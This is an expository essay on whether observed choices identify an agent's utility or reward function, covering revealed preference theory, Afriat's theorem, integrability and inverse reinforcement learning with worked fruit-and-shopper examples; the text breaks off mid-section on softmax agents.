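# Can behaviour reveal a utility function? Identifying what an agent wants from what it chooses

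## Choices, preferences and what it means to identify a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use such functions to predict what people will buy and to judge which policies make them better off. Computer scientists use a similar function, the reward function, to specify the goals of robots and programs. An observer can't see an agent's utility function directly, only its behaviour, such as which option it takes from those on offer or how it acts in some environment over time. Economists have asked since the 1930s whether behaviour is enough to work out the function behind it, and they call their approach *revealed preference*. In the late 1990s, computer scientists took up a version of the same problem, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which they try to infer an agent's reward function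 from its observed actions.

The question took its modern form in a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Many nineteenth-century economists had thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, but the profession had largely dropped that idea by the 1930s. Hicks and Allen had also pointed out in 1934 that many different functions describe the same scale of preferences. Samuelson complained that consumer theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to rebuild the theory from choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker followed in 1950 with a stronger condition on choices. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes this condition as the strongest test of whether a consumer's choices are consistent with maximising utility. Conditions that Samuelson proposed in order to do without utility became the standard means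 of recovering it.

### Choice sets, preferences and utility functions

A *choice set* is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion, such as the fruit in a bowl, the dishes on a menu or the baskets of groceries a shopper can afford. A *choice function* records what the agent takes from each choice set. Some authors let the function return several options when the agent would be content with any of them. This is convenient in theory but awkward in practice, because a shopper's choice of apples does not show whether pears would have done as well.

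A *preference relation* specifies which options are at least as good as which others for the agent. If each of two options is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent between them; if only one is, the agent strictly prefers it. Economists usually assume that the relation is *complete*, so that it compares every pair, and *transitive*, so that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Both assumptions are open to question. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, illustrates the difficulty with transitivity by noting that he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee for every n, yet far from indifferent between one microgram and ten million.

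A utility function u *represents* a preference relation if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Such a function always exists for a finite list of options, and Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, sketches how to build one by numbering the options one at a time. If a new option is exactly as good as one already numbered, it gets the same number. If it is better than all of them, it gets the highest number so far plus one, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets the lowest number minus one. Otherwise it gets the midpoint between the numbers of the options ranked just above and just below it.

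The *domain* of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to. These may be fruits, baskets of goods, states of the world or whole histories, and the choice of domain affects how an observer interprets the data. Border imagines eating a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. If the domain is dishes, an observer has seen three choices from one menu and may conclude that the three dishes are equally good, whereas if it is sequences of lunches, the observer has seen only one choice.

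### Consistent and inconsistent choices

The table shows what three people take from bowls of fruit. We assume for now that none of them is ever indifferent between two fruits, so each person prefers what they take to whatever they leave in the bowl.

| Choice set | Ruth | Omar | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana | apple | banana | apple |
| banana, cherry | banana | banana | banana |
| apple, cherry | apple | apple | cherry |
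| apple, banana, cherry | apple | apple | not observed |

Ruth's column fits the ranking apple above banana above cherry. A utility function that assigns these fruits the values 3, 2 and 1 reproduces all four of her choices.

Omar chooses a banana over an apple, but chooses the apple when the bowl also contains a cherry. No ranking of the fruits produces this pattern. It violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if an agent takes x when y is available, it never takes y and rejects x when both are available. Samuelson, as quoted by Border, wrote that a person who selects batch one over batch two "does not at the same time select two over one".

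Samuelson had shoppers in mind, and prices fix a shopper's choice set. Suppose an apple costs £1 and a banana £2, and a woman spends £9 on one apple and four bananas, although four apples and one banana would have cost her £6. The next week the prices are swapped. She now spends £9 on four apples and one banana, although last week's basket would have cost £6. She bought each basket when she could have afforded the other, so her purchases break the weak axiom.

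Ines's choices satisfy the weak axiom, because no two fruits appear together in more than one of her observed choice sets and so she never has the chance to reverse herself. But she chooses apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, and no utility function can give each fruit in this circle a higher number than the next. Houthakker's *strong axiom* rules out such circles. It requires that if a chain of choices leads from x to y, with the agent taking each option while the next was available, then the agent never takes y when x is available. The *generalised axiom* allows ties. At the end of such a chain, the agent may treat y as equal to x, but never as strictly better.

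A fourth observation, of a choice from the full bowl, would have shown that Ines's choices were inconsistent. Taking the apple would conflict with her choice of cherry over apple, taking the banana with her choice of apple over banana, and taking the cherry with her choice of banana over cherry. This is why the weak and strong axioms are equivalent for an observer who has seen choices from every set of up to three options, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* credits to Amartya Sen. Social scientists rarely have such complete records. Dean explains that the generalised axiom is the right test when the data have gaps, and Afriat's theorem gives it the same role for purchases at known prices.

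### What the numbers mean

The values 3, 2 and 1 fit Ruth's choices, and so do 100, 10 and −100, because only the order matters when she takes the fruit with the highest number. The values 4, 2 and 3 do not fit, since she would then take a cherry over a banana. In general, if u represents a preference relation, another function v represents it exactly when v = T(u) for some strictly increasing function T. Economists call a utility function *ordinal* when it carries no information beyond the ranking, and describe it as unique up to an increasing transformation.

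Hicks and Allen made the point with doubling and squaring. Doubling only changes the units. Squaring turns 3, 2 and 1 into 9, 4 and 1, which widens the gap between apple and banana from 1 to 5 and the gap between banana and cherry from 1 to 3, but Ruth would still choose as before. So no experiment with fruit bowls could test whether she likes apples twice as much as bananas, because this is true under some of the functions that fit her choices and false under others.

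Choices between gambles carry more information. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. There are three possible outcomes: wet, dry but encumbered, and dry and free.

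- With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker takes it.
- With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, taking it yields 4, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker leaves it at home.

Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices. An observer could tell the two walkers apart by varying the forecast. Let p be the chance of dry weather. The first walker is indifferent when 10p = 5, so p is one half. The second is indifferent when 2 + 6p = 4, so p is one third. The probability at which a walker is indifferent therefore shows how far "dry but encumbered" lies from the worst outcome to the best, which is halfway for the first walker and a third of the way for the second.

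Only the numbers at the two ends remain, and the observer can set them freely. If every utility u of the first walker becomes 2u + 3, the outcomes have utilities of 3, 13 and 23, the two acts have expected utilities of 13 and 11, and the switching point stays at one half. An expected utility function is therefore unique up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. All of this assumes that the observer knows what probability the walker assigns to rain.

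### Fitting, identifying and finding

Three questions about a set of choices are easily confused: whether the choices fit some utility function, whether they fit only one, and whether an observer can find it from a finite number of observations. Hal Varian made a similar distinction in 1982, in a passage that Border quotes, between testing whether behaviour is consistent with maximising a preference, recovering the preference, and forecasting behaviour at new prices.

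The axioms answer the first question. A preference relation or utility function *rationalises* a set of choices if an agent maximising it could have made them. The choices need not be sensible. Border describes someone who fears odd numbers so much that they would rather have $2 than $1,001, and a ranking can still rationalise that person's choices.

The second question is about *identification*, a term from econometrics. As Lewbel (2018) explains in *The Identification Zoo*, a quantity is identified, roughly, if knowing everything that unlimited data of a given kind could show would be enough to know the quantity too. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed. A utility function is *identified* within a stated class of candidates if no other member of the class fits the behaviour, apart from harmless rescalings. It is *partially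 identified* if the data rule out some candidates but leave several. Suppose an observer has only seen Ruth take an apple from the full bowl. Two strict rankings fit this choice, one with banana second and one with cherry second. If she then takes a banana over a cherry, only the first ranking still fits.

More data of the same kind do not always help. In an example of Border's, one shopper cares about apples first and uses bananas only to break ties between baskets with equally many apples. A second shopper cares only about apples. As long as both fruits cost something, both shoppers spend all their money on apples, so an observer could record their purchases at every price and income and never tell them apart. A different kind of choice set could distinguish them, such as an apple alone against an apple with a free banana, where the first shopper always takes the banana and the second may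 not. If quantities can vary continuously, the first shopper has no utility function at all, because real numbers cannot represent a ranking that fine.

The number of possible choice sets grows very quickly with the number of options. Ten options form 1,023 sets, and twenty form more than a million. An observer who assumes a strict and transitive ranking needs far fewer, since choices from the 45 possible pairs settle the order of ten options. When goods come in continuous quantities, there are infinitely many possible baskets, so the observer has to infer unseen choices from seen ones. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, show how an assumption can support such inferences. Suppose a shopper chooses three apples and one banana over two apples and four bananas. If more of either fruit is always better for her,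 she must also prefer four apples and two bananas to one apple and three bananas, although nobody has offered her that pair.

Assumptions of this sort are unavoidable, because an agent indifferent between all options could have chosen anything. Total indifference therefore fits Ruth's choices, and it also fits Omar's and Ines's once the observer stops assuming that they are never indifferent. Kübler and colleagues conclude that identification makes sense only within a restricted class of preferences. The observer may assume, for example, that the agent is never indifferent between two options, that it prefers more to less, or that small changes in a basket never cause jumps in its ranking. Kübler and colleagues also need a technical smoothness condition to identify preferences from purchases, and they note that no finite set of observations could show whether it holds. A claim that behaviour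 identifies a utility function is therefore incomplete without a stated class of candidates, and some of its support has to come from outside the choices.

### Agents that act over time

Many agents act step by step, and the usual model for them is the *Markov decision process*. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it by a set of *states*, a set of *actions*, *transition* probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a *reward* function that gives a number at each step. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose there are two states, a valley and an orchard, and two actions, staying and walking to the other place, both of which always succeed.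 The reward is 1 for each step that starts in the orchard and 0 for each step that starts in the valley, and γ is 0.9. Staying in the orchard for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and walking there from the valley is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to walk from the valley to the orchard and stay there. Changing the orchard's reward to 2 would leave the best policy the same, and so would many less obvious changes.

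An environment of this kind resembles one very large choice set whose options are policies, so an observer who watches an agent in a single environment, even for a long time, has in a sense seen it choose only once. Border has the same worry about economic models in which a person picks one detailed contingent plan for an entire life, because almost nothing useful follows from a single observation. To see varied choices, an observer has to watch a sequential agent in new environments, just as they would have to watch a shopper face new prices.

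### Four answers

Writers give four main answers to whether behaviour reveals a utility function. The first is that it does if the choices are rich enough. Supporters can cite conditions that Andreu Mas-Colell gave in 1977, under which a consumer's purchases at all possible prices identify the consumer's preferences. The second is that behaviour reveals as much as anyone needs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity does no harm when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. The third answer, from sceptics, is that an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs and mistakes as well as its wants, and that no record of choices can separate these without assumptions about belief and error. The fourth and most radical is that there is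 nothing behind the choices to reveal. This is close to the view of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who on Border's reading regard preferences as theoretical conveniences rather than real mental states.

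## The case that enough choice sets reveal the preference

An observer has the best chance of recovering a preference when there are few options and the agent is never indifferent between any two. Choices from every pair then determine the whole ranking, and the observer can turn it into a utility function by giving each option the number of others it beats. Ruth's apple, banana and cherry get 2, 1 and 0. Any other strict ranking would contradict at least one of her observed choices. The observer can also use the count to detect an agent who has no ranking. Each of Ines's fruits beats exactly one other, so all three would get 1.

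Preferences over baskets of goods are harder to recover. To argue that it can be done, economists have had to work out how much an observer can infer from a limited record of purchases and what the observer must assume to infer the rest.

### Building a utility function from purchases

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem about finite records of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, present it as an equivalence between four statements. If any one of them is true of a record, so are the others:

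- The purchases fit some preference for which every basket has a slightly better one nearby.
- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference.
- There are numbers uₜ and λₜ for every week t, with every λₜ positive, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for all weeks s and t. Here xₜ is the basket the shopper bought in week t, and pₜ·x is what basket x would cost at that week's prices.
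- The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, which means that an average of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities.

Requiring that every basket have a better one nearby rules out a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. In the inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the basket she bought in week t, and λₜ is roughly the utility of an extra pound to her that week. A basket that would have cost £3 more than hers can be better by at most 3λₜ. One that would have cost £3 less must be worse by at least 3λₜ, or she would have bought it and kept the £3 for something else.

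Suppose that in week 1 apples cost £1 and bananas £2, and a shopper spends £9 on five apples and two bananas. In week 2 the prices swap, and she spends £9 on two apples and five bananas. Each basket would have cost £12 in the other week, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. If the observer sets both λs to 1, then u₁ and u₂ can be any two numbers that differ by at most 3.

Afriat's utility function gives a basket x the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ), taken over all the weeks. With u₁ = 12 and u₂ = 9, a basket of a apples and b bananas gets the smaller of a + 2b + 3 and 2a + b. This fits week 1 because the shopper had £9, so a + 2b was at most 9 for every basket within her means, and none of them could score above 12. Her own basket scores exactly 12. In week 2, by the same reasoning, nothing she could afford scores above 9, and her basket scores 9. Other values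 of u₁ and u₂ give functions that fit equally well:

| Utility of a apples and b bananas | 5 apples, 2 bananas | 2 apples, 5 bananas |
|---|---|---|
| smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b + 3 | 12 | 9 |
| smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b | 9 | 9 |
| smaller of 2a + b + 3 and a + 2b | 9 | 12 |

These functions rank the week 1 and week 2 baskets differently, and the shopper's purchases so far don't favour any one of them. A third purchase can decide between them. In week 3 prices are the same as in week 2, but she has £10 and buys four apples and two bananas. She could have bought two apples and five bananas for £9, so she prefers her new basket to that one. In week 1 the new basket would have cost £8 of her £9, so she prefers the five apples and two bananas she bought then. She therefore prefers the week 1 basket to the week 2 basket, and only the function in the top row is consistent with that ranking.

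In general, if a chain of this kind connects two of the shopper's baskets, every utility function that fits the record ranks them the same way. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) explains that if no chain connects them, an observer can always find a preference that fits the record but puts them in the opposite order. The paper concludes that economists who want to judge whether a shopper is better off can learn nothing from the record beyond what the chains show.

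The hard part of Afriat's theorem is showing that the numbers exist whenever the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) outlines a proof that adds one week at a time. Leaving ties aside, the observer can save for last a basket that cost less than any of the others would have cost that week. They give this basket a u low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the weeks already added, then raise its λ until the remaining inequalities hold too. In practice, a computer finds the numbers by linear programming, a standard technique for solving such inequalities.

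By the theorem, whenever any reasonable utility function fits a record of purchases at fixed prices, a concave one fits too, so such purchases can never show that a shopper's utility is not concave. Choices from other kinds of sets can show this. Suppose she takes ten apples over a basket of six apples and six bananas, and also takes ten bananas over that basket. If more is better, five of each is worse than six of each, and so worse than either ten apples or ten bananas. But five of each is the average of ten apples and ten bananas, so a concave function would rate it at least as high as the lower-rated of the two. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) gives a test of this sort for choice sets of any shape. It identifies exactly which records fit a *convex* preference, meaning one where mixing two baskets never produces something worse than both.

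### What a complete demand function settles

Afriat's observer has a short list of purchases. Suppose instead that the observer knows the shopper's whole *demand function*, which gives the basket she buys at every combination of prices and income. Economists call the problem of recovering a utility function from a demand function *integrability*.

Hosoya (2024), in *Non-smooth integrability theory*, solves it by measuring utility in money. The observer picks some reference prices and asks how much income the shopper would need at those prices to be as well off as she is with a given basket. They imagine prices moving gradually from the current ones to the reference ones, while her income changes at each moment by just enough to cover the change in the cost of what she is buying. The income she ends up with is the utility of the basket she started from.

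A shopper always spends half her money on apples and half on bananas. She has £12, apples cost £1 and bananas £4, so she buys six apples and one and a half bananas. The reference price is £1 for each fruit. As the price of bananas falls to £1, each 1 per cent cut saves her about 0.5 per cent of her income, and the observer takes that saving away. By the time the price has fallen to a quarter of its original level, her income has halved to £6, so the utility of her original basket is 6. The same calculation gives a basket of a apples and b bananas a utility of 2√(ab). With £6 at the reference prices she would buy three of each, and the utility of that basket is also 6, since 2√(3 × 3) = 6.

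The result should not depend on the route by which prices move. This places a condition on the numbers sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂m, where fᵢ is the quantity of good i, pⱼ is the price of good j and m is income. They measure how the shopper's purchases of i respond to the price of j when she gets enough extra money to still afford her old basket. The table of these numbers, the *Slutsky matrix*, must be symmetric. In the example, with this compensation, a small rise in the price of bananas increases her purchases of apples at a rate of 0.75 per pound, and a small rise in the price of apples increases her purchases of bananas at the same rate. The matrix must also be negative semi-definite, which implies among other things that a compensated rise in a good's price never makes her buy more of it. Hosoya proves that, for demand functions that use up the whole budget and do not change too abruptly,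 these conditions hold almost everywhere if and only if some preference accounts for the purchases.

Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, showed that a second preference cannot produce the same purchases if both preferences are continuous, increasing, convex and *Lipschitzian*. The last condition concerns two equally good baskets, x and y, and a slightly better basket z close to x. It limits the ratio between the shortest distance from x to a basket as good as z and the shortest distance from y to such a basket. The same limit holds throughout any region where quantities are neither vanishingly small nor unlimited. Neighbouring indifference curves, each joining equally good baskets, can therefore be closer together in some places than in others, but only within a fixed proportion.

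Hosoya (2020), in *Recoverability revisited*, reaches a similar conclusion from a condition on demand. Within any bounded range of prices and incomes that stays away from zero, purchases must never change by more than some fixed multiple of the change in income. Suppose once a shopper's income passes £100, the number of bananas she buys rises by the square root of the extra pounds. An extra penny then adds a tenth of a banana, or ten bananas per pound, and an extra hundredth of a penny adds a hundredth of a banana, or a hundred per pound. This rate grows without limit as the extra income shrinks, so no fixed multiple is large enough and her demand breaks the condition.

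Such jumps in sensitivity can make the calculation with moving prices ambiguous, because a rule for how fast a quantity changes does not always determine its path. For example, if y starts at 0 and grows at the rate 2√y, it can stay at 0 forever or follow y = t². An observer who adjusts a shopper's income by a rule like this may find several possible incomes at the final prices, and so several ways to rank the same baskets.

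Mas-Colell constructed a case in which this ambiguity occurs. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, describe it as two different preferences, both increasing and strictly convex, that lead to identical purchases at all prices. Both are also continuous. Yet for some baskets x and y, one shopper prefers x and the other prefers y. Even a perfect record of everything they would buy would not distinguish the two shoppers, but offering each of them a choice between x and y would.

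### Finitely many choices between pairs

Direct choices between two baskets avoid this trouble and require no Lipschitz condition. Kübler and colleagues (2020) give a short proof that finitely many such choices are enough to reveal any strict preference, provided that preferences are continuous and more is better. In the proof, a shopper prefers x to y but is never offered that pair. The observer instead offers her a long series of other pairs, chosen so that they eventually come as close as one likes to every possible pair.

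1. Since her preference is continuous, it survives small changes. She still prefers x̄ to ȳ if x̄ has slightly less of everything than x, and ȳ has slightly more of everything than y.
2. Since the series comes close to every pair, the observer sooner or later offers her a pair x̄ and ȳ of this kind, and she takes x̄.
3. Any ranking that fits this choice puts x̄ at least as high as ȳ. If more is better, it also puts x above x̄ and ȳ above y. So it puts x above y.

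The shopper who splits her spending equally ranks baskets by the product of the two quantities. She therefore prefers three apples and three bananas, with a product of 9, to five apples and one banana, with a product of 5. If the observer offers her a choice between a basket of 2.8 apples and 2.9 bananas and a basket of 5.1 apples and 1.2 bananas, she takes the first, because its product is 8.12 and the other's is 6.12. The observer can then infer that she prefers three of each to five apples and one banana.

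Continuity guarantees that such a pair exists. The method fails with the shopper who cares about apples first and uses bananas only to break ties, because her preference is not continuous. She prefers three apples and two bananas to three apples and one banana. But if the observer takes even a sliver of apple from the first basket and adds one to the second, she switches to the second, so the observer never sees the decisive choice. The assumption that more is better carries the result from the nearby pair to the pair in question. Without it, the observer would have to allow for a shopper who liked 2.8 apples and disliked the next fifth of an apple. It also excludes total indifference. Transitivity then joins the three comparisons in the last step.

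The number of choices needed depends on how close the two baskets' products are. If they were 9 and 8.99, the observer would have to wait for a pair that fitted into a much narrower gap, and if the shopper were indifferent, no finite number of choices would prove it. Kübler and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that for any number of observations fixed in advance, some pair remains undecided. But undecided pairs become rare as choices accumulate, and in the earlier paper they show that, with enough choices, the observer can predict the shopper's decision between two randomly picked baskets with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

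The same authors extend the result to purchases, which again requires the Lipschitz condition. They show that if the shopper prefers x to y, some chain of purchases must eventually reveal it. If no chain did, they could construct a second preference that differs from the shopper's only where purchases leave the ranking unrevealed, and that leads to the same purchases at all prices. Mas-Colell's theorem rules this out, because two preferences of this kind with the same demand must be identical. An observer with enough data can therefore predict what the shopper would buy at new prices to within any chosen margin of error, and can calculate the current margin from the record.

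Computer scientists hold such predictions to a stricter standard. They ask how many random observations guarantee that a forecast is probably close to right, whichever shopper is observed. Kübler and colleagues report a 2006 result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no number is enough if the observer assumes only that preferences are convex and that more is better, because the possible demand functions are too varied. A finite number is enough if the observer also assumes the Lipschitz condition.

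One theorem in the 2022 paper shows that an observer can identify every individual's strict preferences without seeing anyone's purchases. The observer needs to see only what goods each person in a market starts with and the prices at which supply equals demand, provided that preferences are smooth and each person's purchases respond to income in a sufficiently distinctive way. The condition on income can fail when the observer sees only a limited range of incomes. Suppose two people each spend half their money on apples, and then their tastes change so that one behaves as if she already had an apple at home and the other as if he owed one. She buys half an apple less than before and he buys half an apple more. Their purchases of bananas also shift by equal and opposite amounts, so prices stay the same and the observer can't detect the change.

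### Estimates that approach the true preference

Most observers would settle for an estimate that improves with more data. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) study an observer who offers the agent more and more pairs of options and, after each round, picks any preference that fits all the choices so far. They ask when these picks converge on the agent's actual preference, regardless of which fitting preference the observer picks each round.

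The main condition is *local strictness*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Total indifference fails this condition, and so does any preference with a broad patch of equally good options. An agent who always wants more money or more fruit satisfies it. If two agents have different locally strict preferences, a sufficiently thorough series of pairs includes at least one that shows the difference, so the agent's choices eventually rule out each wrong hypothesis.

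This does not yet ensure convergence, because the observer might move to a new wrong hypothesis after each round. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which the options are the amounts from 0 to 1, the agent always prefers the larger, and the observer never offers exactly 0. Consider a utility function that falls linearly from 1 at the amount 0 to 0 at the amount 0.1, then rises linearly to 1 at the amount 1. It fits every choice between amounts above 0.1, but gives the amounts 0 and 1 the same utility. If the observer then offers an amount of 0.05, a similar function with its lowest point at 0.01 fits the choices. Every function in the series is locally strict and fits all the choices to date, but in their limit 0 is exactly as good as every other amount, so the observer never learns that the agent dislikes getting nothing.

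This can happen with any agent and any series of pairs. Unless the observer restricts the candidates, there are always locally strict preferences that fit the choices perfectly and converge to total indifference. The observer can prevent this by requiring the class of candidates to be *closed*, which means that the limit of any converging series of candidates is also in the class. For baskets of goods, it is enough to assume that more of everything is strictly better and that the preference satisfies a weak form of transitivity. Expected utility preferences also qualify, apart from total indifference. With a closed class of locally strict preferences, all the observer's possible picks converge to the same limit, which is the agent's preference if that preference is in the class.

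Real people make mistakes, so there may be no preference that fits all their choices. Chambers and colleagues then choose the candidate preference that conflicts with the fewest choices. Suppose Ruth becomes careless and we ask her about each pair a hundred times. She takes the apple over the banana 60 times, the banana over the cherry 70 times and the apple over the cherry 55 times. The ranking apple, banana, cherry conflicts with 40 + 30 + 45 = 115 choices. The next best ranking, banana, apple, cherry, conflicts with 135.

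This method provably finds the right preference in the long run if the pairs are random and the agent is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The observer does not need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and mistakes may be more common with some pairs than with others. But if the agent usually picks the worse option in some kinds of pair, the method will count that mistake as a preference. It also assumes that the choices come from one agent rather than a mixed population.

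Convergence may also be slow. For gambles over three prizes, with an error rate bounded away from one half, the number of choices required by the paper's guarantee grows with the sixteenth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error in the estimate multiplies the number of choices by 65,536. The guarantee gives an upper bound, and an observer may need far fewer choices in practice.

### From the ranking to the numbers

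Everything so far concerns the ranking. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that an observer can recover the ranking perfectly and still end up with useless utilities. The first walker's utilities for being wet, dry but encumbered, and dry and free were 0, 5 and 10. An observer may divide these numbers by 1,000 and then add a constant so that the squares of the three results sum to 1. The results are about 0.572, 0.577 and 0.582. They fit the walker's choices as well as the original numbers did, since only the scale and the zero point have changed. If the observer divides by ever larger numbers and adjusts the constant each time, all three utilities approach 0.577. In the limit the walker appears indifferent between the three outcomes, even though every function before the limit was correct.

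Nobody would choose to rescale utilities as in this example, but a computer searching for any function that fits the data might, even if the overall size of the numbers is fixed. A theorem of Mas-Colell's from the same period shows that some rule for assigning utilities always avoids this problem by giving similar preferences similar functions. He doubted that there was a simple way to find the rule, and Chambers and colleagues see no reason why it should produce the kinds of function that economists use, such as expected utility.

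Their own solution is to anchor the scale at two outcomes whose order everyone knows. If the outcomes are sums of money, the observer can give the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. To find the utility of a sum in between, the observer compares it with a gamble that pays either the largest sum or the smallest. The utility is the probability of winning the largest sum at which the agent finds the gamble and the sure sum equally good. As the estimated preference approaches the true one, the estimated utilities approach the true utilities. In the standard model, where a given sum has the same utility whatever else happens, the estimates of the agent's beliefs about uncertain events converge too.

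Utility can also be measured without money. For baskets of goods, the paper measures a basket's utility by finding the basket with equal amounts of every good that the agent likes exactly as much. A shopper who splits her spending equally between apples and bananas likes six apples and one and a half bananas as much as three of each, so that basket has a utility of 3. With some further restrictions on preferences, the paper proves that estimates of such utilities converge even when the agent makes mistakes. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) reaches a comparable result for purchases. If the shopper only ever buys baskets from a finite list, the data determine the best-fitting utility function on that list up to an added constant, and estimates from longer and longer records approach it.

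The utility numbers still depend on the scale used. Hosoya's calculation gave the same basket a utility of 6 because it measured utility in pounds, with each good priced at £1, but both scales rank all baskets the same way.

### Assumptions that no finite record can check

The Lipschitz condition is an awkward assumption to rely on, because no finite record of purchases can confirm it or easily count against it. Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that a smooth utility function fits any finite record that satisfies the strong axiom, as long as the shopper never buys the same basket at two different sets of prices, measured relative to her income. All smooth preferences of this kind are Lipschitzian, so the condition is compatible with every such record. Kübler and colleagues know of no test for it based on revealed preference.

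Continuity is just as hard to check. The shopper who uses bananas only to break ties makes the same choices as one who assigns a utility of 1,000 to each apple and 1 to each banana, provided that any two baskets differ by either no apples or at least a tenth of an apple, and by fewer than a hundred bananas. Only the second shopper's preference is continuous. For any finite list of choices, an observer could set the utility of an apple high enough that both shoppers would choose identically.

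These gaps matter less than they seem to, because the unverifiable conditions are needed only for some conclusions. Once a chain of purchases has led from x to y, the observer can conclude that the shopper prefers x without knowing whether her preference is smooth or Lipschitzian. The inference needs only a stable and transitive ranking, a shopper who follows it, and the assumption that more is better. The Lipschitz condition guarantees that a chain will appear if the observer waits long enough. An observer who doubts it can still rely on what the record has already revealed, but cannot know whether an undecided pair needs another month of data or will never be decided, as with x and y for Mas-Colell's two shoppers. Estimates are less secure, because for undecided pairs they depend on the observer's choice of candidates.

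The assumption that more is better matters more, and observers can at least detect when people violate it. It is plausible for money and groceries. Chambers and colleagues say they can recover utilities only if the observer already knows some direction of improvement. With paintings or careers there may be no such direction, and the observer would need some other restriction on the candidate utilities. The theorems also require that the agent's ranking stay the same from one choice set to the next. Omar, who prefers a banana to an apple until a cherry appears, violates that requirement. Kübler and colleagues do not intend their results to be applied directly to real data, because of measurement errors and changing tastes. They defend the results by arguing that if even perfect data could not identify a preference, there would be no point in trying to estimate one from real purchases without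 assuming its form in advance.

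## The case that enough environments reveal the reward

An agent watched in a single environment has in effect made only one choice. Researchers who think behaviour can reveal its reward have therefore looked for something to vary, as prices vary for a shopper. They change where actions lead, compare agents that discount the future at different rates, or add a payoff they already know.

### Why one environment is not enough

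The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that even an observer who knows the agent's best policy cannot infer a unique reward from it. A reward that is the same for every action in every state makes all policies equally good, so it fits whatever the agent does. This is the sequential version of the shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

Excluding constant rewards does not help much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an observer can also explain the behaviour with a reward that is positive for whatever the agent usually does in each state and zero for any other action. In early algorithms published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell assumed that reward depends only on the state and, from the many rewards that fitted, picked the one under which the observed policy most clearly outperformed the alternatives.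 This method selects a single reward, but it may not be the agent's own.

In 2016 Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity into two parts. The first is the reward's scale and zero point. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves the best policy the same in every possible environment, so no experiment could detect the change. The second part remains only because the observer has run too few experiments. A dog that always lies by the fire may like the fire or the rug in front of it, and an observer can find out which by moving the rug. Cao and colleagues report Amin and Singh's main result, that an observer who watches the agent in enough suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and zero point.

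### Agents that sometimes take the worse action

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. Many models therefore assume that the agent sometimes takes worse actions, but takes better ones more often. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. Under a *softmax* rule, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). If λ is 1, an action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. As λ approaches 0, the agent almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows, its choices become closer to uniformly random.

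This makes the agent's lapses informative. The observer can calculate the difference between two actions' long-run values by comparing how often the agent takes each one in the same state, much as the walker's switching point showed how far apart three outcomes were.

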